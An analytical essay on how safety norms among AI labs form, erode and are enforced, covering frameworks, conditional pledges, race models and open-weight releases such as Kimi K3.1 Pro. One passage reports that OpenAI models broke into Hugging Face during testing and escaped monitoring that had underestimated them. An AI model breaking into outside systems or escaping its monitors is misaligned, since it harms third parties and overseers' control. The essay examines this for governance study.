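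Governments helped to write these norms down. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to be open about their approach to safety and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

### Who can punish a lab?

A diamond dealer who cheats loses business with other dealers. Labs do little business with one another, so they have little to withdraw from a lab that breaks a norm. There are exceptions, such as Google, which has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power. If the trader's five partners in the worked example had been competitors instead, the trader would have lost no business from a boycott by all five.

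Punishment therefore has to come from other people. Researchers can resign or turn down jobs, customers can buy elsewhere, and investors can demand changes. Critics and evaluators have little to withdraw, but they can influence these groups. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades labs to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That makes it an information intermediary, and it cannot expel anyone.

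Suppose a lab would gain 30 by skipping a safety delay but would lose staff worth 2 a period. With a discount factor, d, of 0.9, that loss is worth 18 today, so customers and investors would have to withdraw at least another 1.33 a period to deter the lab. A lab that expects somebody to win the contest within a few years has a lower d, because its reputation afterwards matters less. At a d of 0.8, the total loss needed to deter it rises from 3.33 to 7.5 a period.

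New labs affect the norms among AI developers by changing where staff and customers can go. A careful new lab makes it easier for them to leave a careless one, but customers can also go to a careless new lab for the kind of model that careful labs are holding back. Slow gossip is not much of a problem among these developers, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers only nine companies, and each can easily follow what the others publish.

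Outsiders can also see some breaches much more easily than others. Anyone can check whether a lab has published a framework, but few people can check how well it tested a model. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

### Who adopted what, and when?

The table covers six labs that signed the Seoul commitments. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, for which seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June.

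| Lab | First safety framework | Later changes | Grade for framework | Grade for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Rewritten in February 2026 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | New version in April 2025, another in progress in August 2026 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | New versions in February and September 2025 | C | C+ |
| Meta | February 2025 | Fuller version by mid-2026 | C− | D+ |
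| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Fuller version by mid-2026 | D | D− |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | None | F | F |

Labs that wrote their frameworks later have lower grades for them, but a lab's age explains little of this. Anthropic began in 2021, only two years before xAI and Mistral, and published the first framework.

Late adopters have also moved in different directions. Meta rebuilt its AI research group in 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs, hiring many researchers from its rivals. Meta rose from sixth in the previous index to fourth, and reviewers credited it with testing more and describing risks in more detail. Meanwhile, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and for the first time it did not return the institute's survey. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing, which included no data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

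The practice of publishing a framework has spread well beyond the labs in the table. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published policies. One is Magic, a coding-model start-up that published its policy in July 2024. The index does not grade start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, or Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025, so it provides little evidence about the newest entrants.

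Some of this spread is due to law. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company says the document is meant to meet baseline legal requirements. A lab that publishes a framework today may therefore be following the law rather than other labs. The restraint norm has much less legal support, and the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

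The earlier labs had not kept all their promises even before the newer ones arrived. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

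### The release of Grok 4

The best-known dispute over these norms began on 9 July 2025, when xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card or any other report on dangerous capabilities. The company was already late with its safety framework. It had published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months, but had not released one by the end of May.

Researchers at rival labs publicly criticized xAI, and TechCrunch (2025) collected their comments in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called its failure to publish a safety report on Grok 4 "reckless", though he conceded that his own company and others had problems with their releases. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had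 tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had followed the norm of testing but broken the norm of reporting results, so outsiders could not tell how good the tests were.

In August, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and the final version of its framework. The criticism may have prompted this, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice at the end of July, which gave it another reason to publish them.

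xAI does not seem to have lost much business over the dispute. On 14 July, while researchers were still complaining, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. Public criticism from rivals can embarrass a lab, but it is a weak punishment if large customers don't join in.

Labs also disagreed about when a report was due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. A lab that accepts this excuse has a harder time explaining why a six-week delay at xAI is a serious breach. Traders had the same trouble when they could all see an act but disagreed about whether it was cheating.

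A year later, xAI had the documents critics had asked for, but their effect on its decisions was doubtful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Reputational pressure would produce this outcome if outsiders could see only the paperwork.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several labs have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the version of April 2025, the company considers what it would do if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It could then lower its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming what had happened. It would also have to:

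- judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledge the change publicly, and
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

These conditions are stricter than the one-sentence summary, "we may adjust our requirements", which Fortune (2025) reported as a focus of criticism. But they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10 and a new lab releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still be the more careful of the two.

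The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each lab can judge its own contribution separately. If the entrant's model creates a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and looser safeguards at one other lab would add 1 percentage point, that lab could call the addition small. If five labs reason this way, the chance rises to about 15 percent. The change would be hardest to undo if the entrant had released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep.

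Anthropic has gone further in making its restraint depend on others. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risks acceptable, a promise it restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier policy as including a commitment to pause. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

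The policy would still oblige Anthropic to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could automate AI research) in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. It must then at least match their efforts to reduce risk.

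New labs make both situations less likely. If each competitor independently has a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 73 percent with three competitors and 39 percent with nine. One careless entrant near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from that promise, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The number of labs therefore matters, even though they can easily keep track of one another.

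Google made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations took similar steps, because those safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind has since effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

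The argument for these clauses is that one lab's restraint may not make anyone safer. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a person who pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but also says Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer promise.

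Critics reply that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

Conditional promises can be effective. Traders in a multilateral boycott also cooperate only with those who cooperate, which keeps them honest. But a boycott takes business away from the offender, while a lab that responds to a careless rival by relaxing its own safeguards puts everyone at risk and may barely hurt the rival. That is closer to the contagion in Kandori's model, where people respond to one defection by defecting against whoever they meet next. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is better designed in this respect, because a rival that becomes more careful can expect Anthropic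 to follow.

### Has one entrant loosened everyone's promises?

There is little sign that an entrant's careless release has led another lab to loosen its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a change publicly, and the reviewer who criticised its clause objected to what it permits, not to any use of it. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because it expected others to be careless. It writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Labs can therefore weaken their promises because they expect a rival to do something wrong, even if it has not yet done so.

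The clearest example of one lab's decision affecting others also involves an early lab, Anthropic. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had been the strictest lab, so its change lowered what critics could demand of everyone else. A newcomer that nobody expected to be careful cannot damage a norm as much by ignoring it. But the reviewer's remark is a judgement about credibility, and OpenAI had added its own clause ten months before Anthropic's change.

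OpenAI then tightened some of its practices in the summer of 2026. During testing in July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented stronger monitoring and security as part of a decision about how fast to proceed with development.

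OpenAI accepted considerable restraints despite competition, at least after a public accident. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also began to monitor its most capable models at every step of their output, which uses about 20 percent more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and said that this required stronger safeguards.

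### Would more labs mean more risk?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models competition between labs as a race among several teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

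Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If there isn't, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A little more caution makes a victory safer but less likely. With n teams, these two effects balance when

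s = μ/(n × e),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams both choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It is therefore worth overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

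s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an e of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. More teams usually mean a smaller lead. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), a third for two teams and a sixth for five when μ is 1. The average chance of disaster rises from 42 percent to 67 percent.

These examples also show that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises from zero when neither knows anything to 42 percent when both know everything. This complicates the case for the norm of reporting test results, because each lab can learn from the reports how close its competitors are. Outsiders can also use the reports to criticise a lab for carelessness, a benefit the model leaves out.

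Even in the model, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With a μ of 5 and an e of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. The best of five teams is likely to be so capable that it can be careful and still expect to win.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, so nobody has a reputation to protect afterwards. This is too pessimistic, because real labs release AI models several times a year, and staff or customers can react to each one. The model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters, which is too optimistic because a lab in fifth place can still do great harm by releasing an AI model that helps people make weapons.

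A new lab can also increase enmity between developers. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, fell out with its leaders, started xAI as a competitor in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. In the model without information, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 has the same effect on safety as doubling the number of teams, so which labs enter may matter as much as how many.

### Norms that decay from within

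Labs might have weakened their norms even if no new competitor had appeared. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Even without recklessness, each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable and the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, managers no longer had to show that a launch was safe, and anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe.

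Barkett and colleagues find four causes in the *Challenger* disaster and two others, and argue that all four are present in AI. Schedules and competition make safety work look like an obstacle. People treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. Warnings do not get from one part of an organisation to the people who make decisions. Overseers also grow too close to those they oversee, and this danger is especially great when labs write, apply and enforce their own frameworks.

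The break-in at Hugging Face fits this account fairly well. Constantin reports the chief scientist's explanation that OpenAI's new monitoring had not covered the escaped model because the company had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI's rules also lagged behind the technology. In the 2025 framework, the company wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it announced that Astra might already have reached that level.

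The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Until it is clear what changed, the newspaper's report is poor evidence that norms have eroded.

Barkett and colleagues accept that looser rules can also mean that a lab has learned something. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether the lab revises its rules after getting new information about safety, as expected if it is learning, or after competitors act, as expected if its standards are drifting.

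The public record is mixed. In October 2024 Anthropic began to assess its models every six months instead of every three because, it said, the shorter interval had left teams too little time for thorough work, which is a plausible lesson from experience. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers did not call for such protection, but the timing suggests pressure to release. Its February 2026 rewrite of the policy was openly about competitors. Two months later it tightened the policy by giving the trust that helps oversee the company the power to approve outside reviewers. OpenAI likewise added its clause about rivals in 2025 but strengthened its monitoring after the accidents of 2026.

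Decay and rivalry cannot be cleanly separated in these changes, since competition is one of the four causes of decay that Barkett and colleagues list. Their Boeing case shows that competition can cause decay even without new entrants. Under pressure from Airbus, an established competitor, Boeing modified its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and two of the modified aircraft crashed. So keeping new labs out would not by itself protect the norms. Barkett and colleagues instead recommend safety teams with the authority to stop a release, and evaluators who do not depend on the labs for money or access.

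### May rivals agree to slow down?

A lab that will pause only if its rivals do needs a way to reach an agreement with them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them attached heavy conditions. Well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and nobody promised to go first. The proposals also did not specify what would start or end a pause.

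Competition law makes such an agreement risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The lawsuit does not prove that any agreement existed, and the labs' promises not to move first suggest that they had not reached one.

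The New York diamond club had similar trouble when it expelled Martin Rapaport, but the labs' problem is worse. Diamond dealers could enforce most of their norms by refusing to deal with individual offenders. Labs that want to slow down together have to limit what they all sell, and competition law exists largely to stop rivals from doing that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

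Meanwhile, the government has brought the labs together itself. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

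This list includes the early labs, Meta and the owner of xAI. Reviewers thought xAI's framework had the least effect on its lab's decisions. Outside auditors could also provide a truly independent check on safety tests, which the Future of Life Institute found missing at almost every lab. Much depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether they may publish what they find. Mistral and the Chinese labs are not among the six, so a lab can still point to a less careful rival.

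The accord does not settle how fast labs should develop AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among labs, combined with government measures to change labs' incentives and help them monitor one another. It made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and said that proposals on pace would follow soon.

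## What changes when developers release model weights?

A lab that runs a model on its own computers can correct a mistake. If customers use the model to break into hospitals, the lab can close their accounts, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, gives up most of that control. As AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, people can remove a released model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model itself. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

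OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, in full, but released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. It then withheld the weights of GPT-3, and much of the industry did the same. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that Meta offered the weights of its model Llama to approved researchers and officials in February 2023, and somebody leaked them a week later. Meta first tried to remove the copies, but in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. The French lab Mistral and the Chinese labs Alibaba and DeepSeek also released open-weight models. Google and OpenAI eventually did too, though they kept their strongest models closed.

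New entrants appear to have eroded a norm of restraint, but it is unclear how strong that norm ever was. Björkegren notes that some observers thought labs became secretive just as their models became valuable. The labs may have been protecting their profits as much as the public.

### Who would have to keep the norm?

Someone who has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model can keep using it no matter who disapproves, so a boycott does them no harm. Many of these people also work alone, with no guild, home town or prison gang that would be held responsible for what they do.

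Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69 percent in the years up to 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17 to 39 percent.

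Most of these models are far too small to be dangerous in the ways labs worry about. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 7,000 times as many. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, much more memory than a home computer has. Far fewer people could therefore misuse a model near the frontier than one might infer from the download figures. But people can rent large computers, and nobody keeps a list of who rents them to run modified models.

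A few groups account for many of the downloads by repackaging other developers' models rather than training their own. They often store each parameter less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Longpre and colleagues found that such groups, including lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 percent of downloads in the most recent year.

In principle, these intermediaries could act somewhat like the diamond bourses and refuse to handle a model that was too dangerous. But a bourse controlled access to other dealers, whereas anyone with the skill can repackage a model. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members predicted that if trusted sites stopped carrying open models, people would get them from less secure sources.

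### When one breach is enough

Even if everyone who might modify a model is beyond reach, a restraint norm could still bind the few developers able to train one. The trouble is that all of them have to keep it. Suppose several developers have equally dangerous models and one open release would put that ability in everybody's hands. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of releasing, the chance that at least one does is

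1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Developers | Chance of a release if each has a 5% chance | Chance each may have if the total is to stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.10% |

A restraint norm will probably fail if twenty developers each keep it 95 percent of the time, even though an exchange norm that twenty traders kept as reliably would work well.

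This can happen even if no developer is reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, and that member is the one most likely to have overestimated its benefits. The group therefore acts too often, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

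Suppose a release would do net harm of 10, and each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6.1. Each developer then has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do net good. With twenty developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is again 64 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members should be less ready to act on their own judgement. They could share their evidence, let a majority decide, or take into account that others have considered the same choice and held back. If each of the twenty developers released only when it estimated a benefit of at least 3.6, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 23 percent. A majority vote among five developers would reach the wrong decision only about 0.1 percent of the time. Both rules would also stop some beneficial releases, and a vote is useful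 only if the losers respect it.

The figures in the table are correct only if developers decide independently, and real developers' decisions are connected. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to be wrong together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the evidence is misleading, and each developer has a 10 percent chance of releasing if it is and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 5 percent chance overall, but with twenty developers the chance of at least one release is 44 percent, compared with 64 percent if their decisions were independent. If all twenty always made the same decision, it would be 5 percent.

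Rivalry, by contrast, makes release more likely. A developer that expects another to release soon may see little point in holding back. If this raised each of the twenty developers' chances of releasing to 10 percent, the chance that at least one would release would be 88 percent.

Like several closed labs, Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, ties its restraint to what its rivals do. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot justified its latest release by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. An open-weight developer following this rule would never be the first to offer a dangerous ability. But whenever a closed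 lab released a stronger model, the rule would allow a stronger open-weight one, whose developer, unlike the closed lab, could not monitor its users or withdraw it.

### How long does a closed lab's restraint matter?

A closed lab's refusal to let its customers use a model for hacking matters until an open-weight model can do the same job. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests.

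| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows again until the next open release. By 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. These five releases show no steady trend. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The research organisation Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

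Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than in general. Barry used Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and in December it said the gap was broadly unchanged.

When open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, a careful lab can achieve only a limited amount alone. If its safeguards prevent 10 units of harm a month, they prevent 40 units before open-weight models catch up from four months behind, but only 20 if the lag is two months. As the lag shrinks, a lab has less reason to exercise restraint. The delay can still be useful if others use it well. AISI describes it as advance notice that an ability will soon be available without a closed lab's protections, and companies can use that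 time to repair their software.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot's latest release is evidence that an open-weight developer can show restraint when no other developer could have forced it to. The company noticed that its models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data used partway through training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed this material from both before training Kimi K3.1 Pro for release, but kept the general coding tasks.

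It also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent.

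The cuts made Kimi K3.1 Pro modestly worse at hacking, which was enough to drop it below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did far better than Moonshot's own Kimi K3, which scored 33.3 percent.

AISI got less reassuring results when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated computer networks. Kimi attacked them about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42. So Moonshot's rule, which compares its models with closed ones, allowed a release that considerably increased the cyberattack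 capability anyone can download.

The effects of filtering training data may last longer than those of training a model to refuse, because someone who wants to restore the removed ability has to supply the missing material. That may not be very hard, since much writing about security is public.

Moonshot's reasons for doing this are also unclear. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before the launch. Moonshot must have filtered the data before then, though it could have anticipated the controls. It published a rule and a measurement that critics can now ask other developers to match.

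### What open-model communities enforce themselves

People who share open-weight models do enforce some norms on one another. Lee and colleagues read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, written between March 2023 and January 2025. When someone posted impressive test results, experienced members described tasks the model had failed or pointed out that the tests might be hand-picked. The original poster usually ran new tests or released an improved version. Members praised people who shared useful tools, and two developers published the code for their apps after others showed interest.

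These norms resemble exchange norms. An exaggerated claim mainly wastes the time of people who try the model, and they soon discover the exaggeration. The forum has little power to exclude anyone, and members unhappy with a shared tool can copy it and start their own version, as one did with the popular program llama.cpp. Criticism and praise seem to be enough to enforce these norms because the stakes are low and most people posting want others to use their work.

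The forum's members did not enforce a norm of restraint. They thought bad actors would exist with or without open models, so they saw little added risk in letting people modify models freely. Some wanted versions without safety filters, for uses such as writing horror stories. A developer who removed a model's safeguards could therefore gain standing there. This evidence comes from one forum, and the comments end in January 2025, when open-weight models were much less capable of hacking.

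The community's longest argument is over the term "open source". In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses it for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. He calls models "open-weight" if only the weights are available. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for detailed information about the training data.

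Members of r/LocalLLaMA had at least three views on what makes a model open source. Some would call a model open source only if others could rebuild it from scratch. Others thought publishing the code for running a model was enough, because traditional software licences never required every component to be open. A third group cared more about whether a release was useful, and worried that strict definitions would discourage companies from sharing anything. One member asked the others to be more grateful to Meta for its free models.

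Without agreement on what counts as a breach, criticism has had limited effect on what developers disclose. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data made up 79 percent of downloads up to 2022 and only 39 percent in 2025. These figures measure downloads, so the share could have fallen because users' preferences changed, even if no developer disclosed less. But none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the data information that the definition requires.

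The argument may have changed what companies call their models more than what they release. Moonshot AI accurately calls its model "open-weight" in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A company can satisfy the part of the norm about labels by changing a word, while publishing its data could help competitors and expose it to lawsuits.

### Can outsiders enforce norms better when they have the weights?

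Supporters of open release argue that it makes developers easier to hold to account. Outsiders have to take much of a closed lab's safety report on trust. With the weights, they can test a model without asking permission, and the developer cannot quietly change it during testing. Lee and colleagues cite research in which access to weights allowed people to attack models more thoroughly, study their inner workings, discover how easily their safeguards break and develop ways to make them safer.

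This helps in detecting breaches, but outsiders can learn a lot without it. In July 2026, before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the model significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to Faisal, AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own online service. Evaluators who rely on such a service need the developer to give them access.

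Even with a model's weights, outsiders can't check some claims about it. Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat its comparison of the filtered and unfiltered models, because it released only the filtered one. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history unclear.

If outsiders find something dangerous, they can punish the developer to some extent. Moonshot still sells subscriptions and paid access to its models after publishing the weights, so it could lose customers. But a boycott would not affect the copies already in circulation. The best time to object is therefore before the weights come out, which is possible because Moonshot launches its models online first. It planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 within 11 days of the launch, and the British and American institutes had preliminary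 results in time. The gap was about as long for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but AISI did not publish its findings until more than a month after the weights came out.

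## Do developers in China and elsewhere keep the same norms?

Chinese developers make many of the most capable open-weight models, and their own documents only partly support the idea that norms among AI developers are weakening because foreign entrants never shared them. By December 2026, several had made promises that resemble American ones, and a few had held back part of a model or delayed its release. But Chinese developers publish much less about their tests than American developers do, and foreigners have few ways to punish a developer that breaks its word.

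### Who signed which promises

The UK government's list of the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024 included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Signers were supposed to define which risks they would not tolerate and to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris that month.

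In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. The essay *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, more transparency and safety research. It includes no equivalent of the most demanding Seoul commitment, to withhold a model that is too dangerous. A company could apparently keep the whole pledge and still release a model that scored alarmingly high on the company's own tests for dangerous abilities.

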